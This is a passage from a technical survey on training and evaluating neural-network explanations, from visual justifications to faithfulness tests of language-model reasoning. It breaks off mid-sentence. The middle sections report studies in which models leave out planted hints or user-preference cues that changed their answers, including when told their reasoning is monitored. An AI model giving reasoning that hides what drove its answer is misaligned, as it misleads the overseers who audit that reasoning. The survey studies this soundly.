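Park and colleagues' model works in a fixed order. First, an answering network takes the image and the question and chooses one of 3,000 common answers. It has its own attention map, which helps produce the answer. An explanation network then makes a new map from the image, the question and the chosen answer. It divides the image into a 14×14 grid and gives each cell i a score:

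zᵢ = g(xᵢ ⊙ q ⊙ a)

Here xᵢ stands for the image features in the cell, q for the question, a for the answer and g for a small network. (The formulas leave out some learned layers that adjust the vectors.) A softmax, as in Stack-NMN, turns the scores into weights αᵢ, and the network uses them to average the image features:

v = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

The weights αᵢ form the map the user sees. Finally, a recurrent network generates the sentence one word at a time from v ⊙ q ⊙ a.

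When asked "Is this a healthy meal?" about one photograph, the model answered "no", pointed to a hot dog and wrote that it had a lot of toppings. When asked the same question about another photograph, it answered "yes", pointed to the vegetables but not the bread, and wrote that there was a variety of vegetables on the table.

The model learned where to point from the written rationales, through an explanation loss on each word, without being shown any examples of correct pointing. If the next word in a rationale is "vegetables", the model can predict it more easily when the vegetables have high weights, so training shifts the weights towards them.

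### What the explanations improved

Three judges compared the model's sentences with human rationales on 1,000 test examples from each dataset, all of which the model had answered correctly. The judges didn't know which sentence was the human one. In a separate test, people guessed whether the model had answered a question correctly, which it had half of the time. They saw the image, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer.

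| Explanation | Sentence at least as good as a person's: VQA-X | ACT-X | Correct guesses about the model: VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Model trained on descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained on rationales, no pointing | 40.1% | 21.4% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Trained on rationales, with pointing | 45.1% | 38.2% | 70.0% | 80.5% |

Pointing improved the sentences on both datasets, but much more on ACT-X. The VQA-X result is less certain because *Attentive Explanations*, the earlier version of the paper, used a smaller VQA-X and found no benefit (33.6% with pointing and 34.4% without). In that version, almost 30% of the model's VQA-X sentences were exact copies of training sentences, versus under 1% on ACT-X. The paper suggests that the training data lacked variety, since VQA-X had one rationale per question and ACT-X had three per image.

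Learning to write justifications also seems to have improved the model's pointing. Park and colleagues compared its two attention maps with the regions that people had outlined, using a rank correlation that is 0 for unrelated maps and 1 for a perfect match. On VQA-X, the answering network's map scored 0.22 and the explanation map 0.34. On ACT-X, the scores were 0.01 and 0.39. Training on written rationales may not account for the whole improvement, because the explanation map also has the chosen answer as an input, and the answering network's map doesn't. The explanation map also isn't the one that produced the answer, so the justification may not give the real reason.

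The gains in guessing are large, at 12.5 points on VQA-X and 29 on ACT-X, but much of this probably comes from how the test worked. The model writes its sentence to support its own answer. In one example, the sentence mentioned a woman "strumming a guitar" when the correct activity was playing the cello. Anyone who knows the correct answer can tell from this that the model was wrong, without learning why. So the test measures, at least in part, how clearly an explanation reveals the model's hidden answer. That would also explain why even a model trained on descriptions helped people so much.

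These gains are all in the quality or usefulness of explanations. Park and colleagues don't report whether training on rationales changed how often the model answered correctly. It could not have done so in some of their VQA experiments, because they froze the answering network's weights before training the explanation network. In others they kept adjusting those weights, and for activities they trained both networks together, but they give no accuracy for a matching model trained without rationales. *Attentive Explanations* reports that the answering network scored 63.0% on VQA, slightly above the 62.5% of MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition. That improvement came from a simpler way of combining the image with the question, before any training on explanations. So neither version of the paper tests Darrell's hypothesis about accuracy.

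### Checking each phrase against the image

Neither the bird model nor the pointing model has any step that checks whether what it mentions is really there. Many cardinals have a red beak, so a model can learn to mention one whenever the classifier says "cardinal". Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a check called a phrase-critic, which works as follows:

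1. The 2016 bird model writes 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A set of grammatical rules picks out the phrases that describe the bird, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. An existing network, trained on other photographs, finds the region that best matches each phrase and gives the match a score.
4. The critic, a small recurrent network, takes in all the phrases, regions and scores and gives the sentence a single relevance score.
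5. The system discards sentences that the bird model itself considers very unlikely, and chooses the one with the highest relevance score from the rest.

The matching scores can't simply be averaged because they aren't comparable. A belly has less definite edges than an eye, so a correct "yellow belly" may score lower than a correct "yellow eye". Discarding unlikely sentences is necessary because the critic would otherwise give a higher score to a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice.

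To train the critic, the researchers needed sentences that were slightly wrong. Sentences from other photographs were often too obviously wrong, or happened to be true of this bird as well. They therefore altered details in correct sentences, changing "red head" to "black head" for example, and made ten false versions for each image. The loss is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

where S_true and S_false are the critic's scores for a correct sentence and an altered one. If they score 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is zero. If the altered sentence scores 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

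Human raters checked the chosen sentences for 2,000 test photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62% of the critic's sentences, compared with 52% when the system chose the most fluent sentence and 50% when it averaged the matching scores. (The figures in the paper's text are slightly lower than those in its table, but in the same order.) The share of individual phrases that were correct rose much less, from 76.6% to 78.0%. Hendricks and colleagues suggest this is because they trained the critic to compare whole sentences. The same pattern could appear if the critic preferred sentences with fewer phrases, since these have fewer chances to be wrong.

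Even with the critic, nearly four in ten sentences contained a mistake. The right region can be found and still be described incorrectly. In one photograph, a bird with a black beak was holding a red fruit, and the chosen sentence described the beak as red.

The critic was more impressive at finding deliberate errors in ordinary captions. On FOIL, a dataset of captions in which one word may be wrong, it recognised whether a caption was correct 87% of the time, compared with 64% for the best earlier system. To locate the wrong word, the researchers removed each word in turn and chose the one whose removal raised the score most. This found the error in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for the next best method.

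The same scores can explain why a bird is *not* some other species. The system takes phrases typical of a similar species and selects the one that matches the photograph worst. For a cardinal, the explanation could be that it isn't a vermilion flycatcher because it doesn't have black wings. But the critic only compares phrases with the photograph, so its scores don't show whether the phrases influenced the classifier's decision.

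### Justifications from current models

Vision-language models, language models that also take images as input, can answer and explain without a separate explanation network. A user can ask for the reason after the answer or before it, whereas Park and colleagues' model could not give the reason first.

Whether a model explains before or after it answers can change the answer. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, gave two small models the same instructions and varied only whether the answer or the explanation came first. One task was to decide whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. On contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an F1 score of 79% when it explained first and 52% when it answered first. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, did better when it answered first, scoring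 76% compared with 62%. An explanation can therefore improve or worsen a decision if it comes first, but one that comes afterwards is a justification in the same sense as the grebe's red eye, because it can't influence the decision.

These models easily produce fluent reasons, even when no valid reason exists. *VisionTrap* (2025) reports that several models answered unanswerable questions about images and justified their answers.

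He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied what such explanations do to people who can't see the image, as when a blind person asks about a photograph. They had models answer first and then explain, and scored each explanation in two ways that closely resemble the requirements for the grebe. For visual fidelity, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and another call to the same model answers them:

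visual fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

For contrastiveness, the researchers hide any mention of the possible answers and use a language model to estimate how strongly the explanation supports each one:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all the answers

In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon, citing the shadows and a clock on a building but not the time on the clock. Half of the visual details in the explanation were correct, so its visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation's support scores were 0.98 for "noon", 0.72 for "afternoon" (the correct answer) and 0.01 for "morning", so its contrastiveness was 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) = 0.57.

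The researchers then asked people to judge, without seeing the image, whether a model's answers were correct. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge, people's judgements were 11.1 points more accurate when they saw the product of the two scores next to the explanation than when they saw the explanation alone. They also believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. These figures exclude cases where people said they were unsure, and the models in the study (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o) are well behind the best current ones.

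Relabelling the number as general "AI confidence" made almost no difference. The number helped people because it tended to be higher when the answer was right, whatever they thought it measured. Neither the explanation nor the model was more accurate than before.

*ExCritique* (2026), a tool for reviewing large numbers of these explanations, uses both scores and adds a third for the share of relevant visual concepts that an explanation covers. The first two start from what the explanation mentions, so they can miss important parts of the image that the explanation leaves out.

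## Does a learned justification report the real reason?

Most models that justify their decisions learned to do so from sentences that people wrote. The explanation loss rewards them for predicting each word of the human sentence, regardless of how they reached the label. Training therefore favours the person's reason even when the model used a different one. If a network recognises western grebes by the water around them but the human sentence mentions a red eye, writing "red eye" gives a lower loss than writing "water", even though the water was the network's real reason.

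Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, point out that a large network may learn to label and to imitate human reasons equally well without sharing any information between the two tasks. One way to connect the tasks is to predict the label from the explanation alone. They tried this on CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions with human explanations. A predictor that saw only the human explanation and the possible answers was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for one that also saw the question. When a separate network wrote the explanations, the explanation-only predictor was right 45.5% of the time. People write explanations to accompany a question, so they leave out what the question already makes clear. Most systems therefore use one network to produce both the label and the explanation, and researchers have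 to test whether the two are connected.

### Contradictions, noise and shared words

In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) looked for contradictions among a model's explanations. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis, decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, and gives a reason. The researchers trained a second network to write a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They then reversed each of the original model's explanations, for example by deleting "not", and had the second network write a hypothesis that might lead the original model to give the reversed explanation. Finally, they gave this hypothesis to the original model.

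For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the model labelled "A guy is outside in the snow" as something that must be true, with the explanation that snowboarding is done outside. It labelled "The guy is outside" as false, with the explanation that snowboarding is not done outside. The method found an estimated 443 different contradictory pairs with realistic hypotheses from 9,824 test examples, a success rate of about 4.5%. A manual search by the researchers had found none. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (2023) presents a faster method that detects more contradictions.

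Contradictory explanations reveal a fault in a model, but the model may still be reporting its reasons accurately. Camburu and colleagues note that a model could detect a dog in a picture when processing one question and miss it when processing another, so "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" would both be faithful explanations. Their model predicts the label from the explanation alone, so its contradictions are better evidence of bad reasoning than of false reports. Conversely, a model that always gives the same false reason would pass a test for contradictions.

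Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the connection between label and explanation more directly. They trained T5, a small language model, to produce both, then added random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the explanations had stayed sensible after the labels broke down, the two could not have been closely connected. On one version of CoS-E, both held up until the noise variance reached 15 and had broken down by 20.

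They also masked the words that most influenced the label and retrained the model. This harmed its explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that most influenced the explanation likewise made the labels worse.

T5 passed both tests, but a model that computed its answer and its justification separately might have passed them too. Enough noise in the question would disrupt both computations, and both might need the word "friends" in a question about eating with friends. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe the tests as checking necessary but not sufficient conditions for faithfulness.

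### Planting a cue

Researchers can get firmer evidence by supplying a cause for the model's answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Recent studies apply this test to chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. This reasoning can influence the answer because it comes first, but it may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and a shortcut that bypasses it. A model that takes the shortcut may still write convincing reasoning.

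According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biases in prompts could change models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning. The paper also reports that in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of active parameters explained very little of this variation.

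The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young mainly used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. An alternative method counted certain key phrases as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
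| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automatic grader expects this" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model may mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer as if it had reached it independently. A phrase search would count this as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge would not. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, is also nearly twice the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. These percentages therefore shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of the models. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning referred to the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer shown to the user did so in only 28.6%.

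Cues in ordinary use are rarely so explicit. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came either in the user's message or in a tool result, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history. When a model's answer took the user's preferred side, they measured how often its reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when it had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap.

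Some of these answers may have taken the preferred side by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases in which the model was uncommitted without the cue. They also used identical text for the user's message and the tool result, so a difference in wording can't explain that gap.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against measuring faithfulness by whether the reasoning mentions a hint. Reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and it can mention the hint in a final check even though the hint had no influence. An omission is most serious when the hint alone determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and that models often keep "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer. A multiple-choice question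 with the answer planted in the prompt requires little reasoning, so tests that use such hints may underestimate faithfulness on harder problems.

### Training on measured behaviour

The same experiment can supply training data. If a model answers A with a hint and C without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to C. Researchers can generate thousands of such explanations without asking anyone for a reason. The explanation loss then rewards explanations that match what the model did rather than what a person would say.

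Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to give three kinds of explanation. The models describe what kinds of input activate a particular direction in the network's internal activity, predict what happens when researchers replace part of that activity with activity from a different prompt, and predict the effect of removing a hint. The researchers also trained a different model on the same explanations to test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. The table shows how often each explainer's predictions about Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

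| Explainer | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training was clearly necessary, and Qwen learned to explain Qwen better than Llama did. But an explainer doesn't have to be the same model, and similar internals evidently helped more than size. On descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's internal features, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 and its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two models' activity.

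The term "self-explanation" fits this imperfectly, because Li and colleagues kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy to explain it. Training changes the copy, so it ends up describing a model slightly different from itself.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, examined what happens as the two models diverge. They started with Qwen3-8B, recorded its answers with and without a cue, and derived explanations from them. They then trained the model on these fixed explanations while holding its behaviour near the original:

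total loss = explanation loss + μ × KL(original answers, current answers)

KL measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and μ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

The behaviour still changed somewhat. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so the training explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B in both cases. If it has memorised how the original behaved, it will still predict a change. If its explanations follow its current behaviour, it will predict no change, contrary to the explanations it learned from.

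Guo and colleagues found that the trained model's explanations usually matched its current behaviour. On questions with hints, the explanations matched what the trained model did about 88% of the time and what the original model had done 78.5% of the time. Where the two models behaved differently, the explanations matched the trained model in 79% of cases, compared with 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for predictions of whether the model would refuse a request from a user with a given role. The untrained model, given a few examples, explained itself correctly only 14–18% of the time. Explanations also matched current behaviour better than original behaviour in four other models, including Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b.

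To check whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the new behaviour and its explanations. The copy explained the first trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly 88% of the time.

Without the KL term, the model's behaviour changed much more and the effect reversed, with explanations fitting the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations must stay mostly true of the model as it changes. To test this, they generated new explanations at every step and made a chosen share of them false. When at least 70% of the training explanations were true, the model's own explanations followed its current behaviour. When 60% or fewer were true, the model explained neither its current nor its original behaviour well.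 The researchers also trained Qwen only on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with Qwen's on just 53% of examples. The trained Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama or the original Qwen, but its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

The researchers also copied the network's internal activity from one prompt to another. Changes that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the KL term and 0.20 for the untrained one. This suggests that the explanation draws on some of the same activity as the answer. The evidence is weaker for the answer without the hint, which the explanation has to name, because a correlation appeared only when they copied activity in one direction between the prompts.

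In the most practical experiments, the model learned new behaviour from other data while also training on the explanations. Some of this data was nonsense questions about imaginary science, with answers but no explanations. The model then correctly explained its behaviour on 90.5% of these questions, and on 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A model trained only on the original explanations predicted this behaviour no better than chance. Explanations also reflected the changes caused by four more realistic kinds of data, including warm, empathetic conversations that make models more likely to agree with the user. A developer could therefore ask a model about side effects of its training without collecting new explanations.

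All of these changes happened during explanation training, so the experiments don't establish that explanations would remain accurate if a developer altered the model afterwards. Each model also learned to answer only one kind of question, in a fixed form, about a cue the researchers had already chosen. The account of why coupling occurs is also incomplete. Raising the learning rate moved behaviour further from the training explanations. Under that account, this should have weakened the effect, but the effect grew stronger.

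Training a model to explain its refusals may also reduce its performance on other tasks. A version trained on both refusal explanations and general web text scored about five points lower on grade-school mathematics and seven lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, though most other scores changed little. The web text could have caused some of that loss.

In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in a model's ordinary responses, without planted hints, and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Models trained on the results of such experiments got better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including on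 prompts from a new source and on planted hints. An earlier method that trained models on hints had gained 35 points on hints but only two on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues got mixed results when they trained models to answer the open question of *why* they had done something, which is harder because a yes-or-no question already names the possible cause.

A model's accurate answers about itself also don't prove that it inspects its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models might have been guessing from the text. Guo and colleagues' comparison with a fresh copy makes such guessing a less likely explanation of their result. They claim only that explanations match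 behaviour, not that the model is aware of its computations.

### Whether an unfaithful justification is any use

An explanation must be faithful to be useful for debugging, safety checks or finding unintended bias, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that change a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. The search found one such factor when Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications. An auditor could confirm that every reason the model gave was true of the applicant and still not learn which factor had changed the decision.

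Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need the model's real reason, as long as they can check the justification. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author found it. Likewise, if a model's justification for calling a meal healthy is that there are vegetables on the table, the user can look for the vegetables, whatever led the model to its answer. The people in He and colleagues' study couldn't make such a check because they couldn't see the photograph.

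Prediction lies between these uses, because a person may want to know how the model will treat the next case. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this as a measure of usefulness, while Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, treat it as a test of faithfulness itself. Mayne and colleagues had five language models predict how another model would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. They scored the explanations by

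gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 76%, they achieve 20% of the possible improvement (0.06 / 0.30). Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

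In roughly 5–15% of cases, though, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

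## How does an explanation loss change what a network learns?

Training with an explanation loss has the same general objective whatever form the explanation takes. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write it as

total loss = L_task(f(x), y) + λ L_expl(e(f, x), r)

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for the input x, y is the correct label, e(f, x) is the explanation of that prediction and r is the rationale. Methods differ mainly in what they use as the explanation.

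### What the loss compares with the rationale

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly. A person marks the irrelevant inputs in a mask A, where A_d is 1 if input d is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The penalty for one example is

λ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

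where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. For the network that recognised wolves by the snow, A would be 1 over the background, and the loss would go up whenever slightly brighter snow shifted the probabilities. Ross and colleagues don't try to enlarge the gradients of relevant inputs. A confident network's output barely responds to small changes, and nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

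KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, penalise gradients both inside and outside a box around the object, with a separate weight for each. If the two weights are equal, the box has no effect and the penalty becomes double backpropagation, a 1992 method that makes a network less sensitive to all its inputs and can improve accuracy without any rationale. An accuracy gain from a gradient penalty therefore may not come from the rationale.

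Gradient penalties are expensive because they need second derivatives. Training has to know how each weight affects the loss, and this loss already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs. For one weight w and one input x, let P = (∂f/∂x)². Then

∂P/∂w = 2 × ∂f/∂x × ∂²f/∂w∂x

In a linear model, f = wx, the calculation is easy because ∂f/∂x is w, the mixed derivative is 1, and the penalty is w². In a deep network, training requires backpropagating from the output to the pixels to get the gradient, then backpropagating through that whole calculation. Rieger and colleagues note that this more than doubles the memory needed.

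They avoid the second derivative by penalising scores from contextual decomposition. This method splits each number in the network into β, the part due to a chosen group of inputs, and γ, the part due to everything else. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, give the rules for common layers. A layer multiplies β and γ by its weights separately, then divides its constant term between them in proportion to their sizes. At a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the rule is

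new β = ReLU(β)

new γ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

Suppose a coloured patch contributes 3 to a unit, the rest of the image contributes −1, and the constant is 0.4. The patch gets three quarters of the constant, so β = 3.3 and γ = −0.9. After the ReLU, β is still 3.3 and γ is 2.4 − 3.3 = −0.9, so the two parts still add up to the unit's output of 2.4.

The value of β at the end of the network is the group's score, and the explanation loss is its absolute difference from a target. Rieger and colleagues used a target of zero for the coloured patches in a set of skin photographs, where about half of the benign images had a patch and none of the cancerous ones did. The network computes the score during its forward pass, so ordinary training can reduce it. The score can also cover combinations of inputs. To teach a network to recognise digits by shape instead of colour, Rieger and colleagues set the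 target for each individual pixel to zero, so that only combinations of pixels could contribute to the prediction. However, each type of layer needs its own rule, which, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out, makes the method hard to use with some architectures.

Other losses compare a whole attribution map with a target. For text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses the squared distance between the model's normalised word scores and a set of target scores. If the target for "The plot was dull" is (0, 0.2, 0, 0.8) and the model's scores are (0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2), the loss is 0.54. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the score for "plot" and raising the score for "dull".

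Images need more care because the target is often a rough box. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), on medical images, warns that a box drawn around a lesion also contains healthy tissue. A loss that rewarded the explanation map for filling the box would teach the network to use that tissue as evidence. Even a well-aligned map proves little about how the network behaves. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains networks with object masks and reports that their maps overlap more with the masks, but cautions that this overlap doesn't show that a model is robust or relies on the right causes.

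The network can also write its explanation as a sentence, in a second output. The explanation loss is then the word-by-word cross-entropy that Park and colleagues used. This loss doesn't depend on how the network reached the label, so it can affect the label only through weights that the two outputs share. For a related reason, *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) distinguishes attribution losses, which act as a prior on which models are plausible, from written explanations, which are an additional target to predict.

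### Editing the training data instead

A rationale can be useful without an explanation loss. KC and Zhang include a method called Blackout, which sets every pixel outside the box to zero and then trains as usual. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, test a milder version that also trains the network on a view of each image with only the object visible. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because people's masks can be wrong, and a penalty discourages the network from using the marked inputs but leaves them available.

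A gradient penalty applies only at the training examples. Suppose a corner patch is either black (brightness b = 0) or white (b = 1) in every training photograph, and the network's output depends on it as 3b² − 2b³. The slope is 6b − 6b², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero. But changing the patch from black to white moves the output from 0 to 1.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analyse this problem in a simple statistical model with two inputs. They show that zero gradients at the training points keep the output stable elsewhere only if the model is also very smooth, which can cost accuracy. A small neural network behaved in the same way. Their alternative is to alter the irrelevant inputs during training and require the same answer:

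total loss = L_task(f(x), y) + α max L_task(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant inputs, α is a weight, and the maximum is over all changes ε up to a chosen size. When many inputs are irrelevant, there are too many possible changes to cover. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which D irrelevant inputs all reveal the label and one relevant input has noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes gives the relevant input a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, the weight is 0.5 with ten irrelevant inputs but only 0.01 with 990. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining altered inputs with a gradient penalty.

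Attribution losses can also interfere with the task loss. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, point out that the two losses may push a weight in opposite directions, so that it hardly moves. Their method alternates between training the network on the labels and training an added layer to make the internal features of the full image resemble those of an image that shows only the marked region.

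In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, training on object-only views raised accuracy on shifted tests by up to 4.8 points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for losses on the attribution map. The views helped less when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole image, which a mask can't remove.

### Removing a misleading cue

A small model puts numbers on the case of the wolves and the snow. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two inputs:

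x₁ = y + noise of variance 1

x₂ = y + noise of variance 0.25

Think of x₁ as the shape of the animal and x₂ as the snow. The snow is the more reliable clue in training. The model predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training chooses the weights by least squares with a penalty on w₂:

loss = average of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λw₂²

This is a gradient penalty of the kind Ross and colleagues use, since the gradient of the model's output with respect to x₂ is w₂. With unlimited training data, the loss becomes

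(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + 0.25w₂² + λw₂²

Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives w₁ = 1 − w₁ − w₂ and w₂ = w₁/(0.25 + λ). Without a penalty (λ = 0), the weight on the snow, w₂, is four times the weight on the animal, w₁. In the shifted test, the signal in x₂ is a random sign independent of y, as if wolves and huskies were equally likely to stand in snow.

| Explanation weight λ | w₁ | w₂ | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
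|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 98.7% | 53.9% |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.286 | 95.3% | 76.3% |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The accuracies follow from the normal distribution. When both signals agree with the label, the prediction for y = 1 has mean w₁ + w₂ and variance w₁² + 0.25w₂², so the model is right with probability

Φ((w₁ + w₂) / √(w₁² + 0.25w₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When the snow points the wrong way, w₁ + w₂ becomes w₁ − w₂. The model without a penalty is then right only 9.0% of the time. Averaging this with 98.7% gives 53.9%, hardly better than guessing.

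Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how often the cue will be right in use. If the snow matches the label in a share q of cases, the unpenalised model's accuracy is 0.987q + 0.090(1 − q), which equals 84.1% when q is about 0.84. Ignoring the snow completely is therefore more accurate only if the cue is wrong in more than about 16% of cases.

More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because these weights are already the ones an unlimited supply would produce. Engineers usually choose a setting such as λ by measuring accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, accuracy here is highest when λ is zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the task loss and the explanation loss are of similar size. Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by its accuracy on the shifted test itself, which gives a favourable estimate, since a developer may have no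 such data.

Editing the training data by adding random noise of variance λ to x₂ would have exactly the same effect in this model. The noise raises the expected squared error by λw₂², which is the penalty, so the model learns the same weights without an explanation loss. In deep networks the two methods can give different results, as the example of the black and white patch shows.

### Narrowing the search

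A rationale can also help when no cue is misleading, by telling the network which inputs it can ignore. Suppose a number depends on one of 50 inputs, plus noise of variance σ², and a linear model has to learn this from n examples. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, least squares with d inputs has an expected excess error of

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

This is the squared error beyond the unavoidable error from noise. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives this as the established result for Gaussian inputs. It also proves that, for any input distribution, no method can guarantee an excess error below σ²d/(n − d + 1) for all possible true weights. Gaussian inputs are therefore close to the easiest case.

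With σ² = 1, removing the 49 irrelevant inputs has the following effect:

| Training examples | Excess error with 50 inputs | With the one relevant input |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

With 100 examples, the total error, including the noise, falls by half, from 2.02 to 1.01. With 10,000 examples, it falls by about half a percent. The rationale is equally correct in both cases, but with 10,000 the model can learn from the data that the other inputs don't matter.

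A partly wrong rationale can still help if data are scarce. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, calculate when it pays to keep only r of the d inputs although the others carry some signal. If B is the variance of the signal that the remaining inputs can't supply, dropping the others lowers the expected error only when

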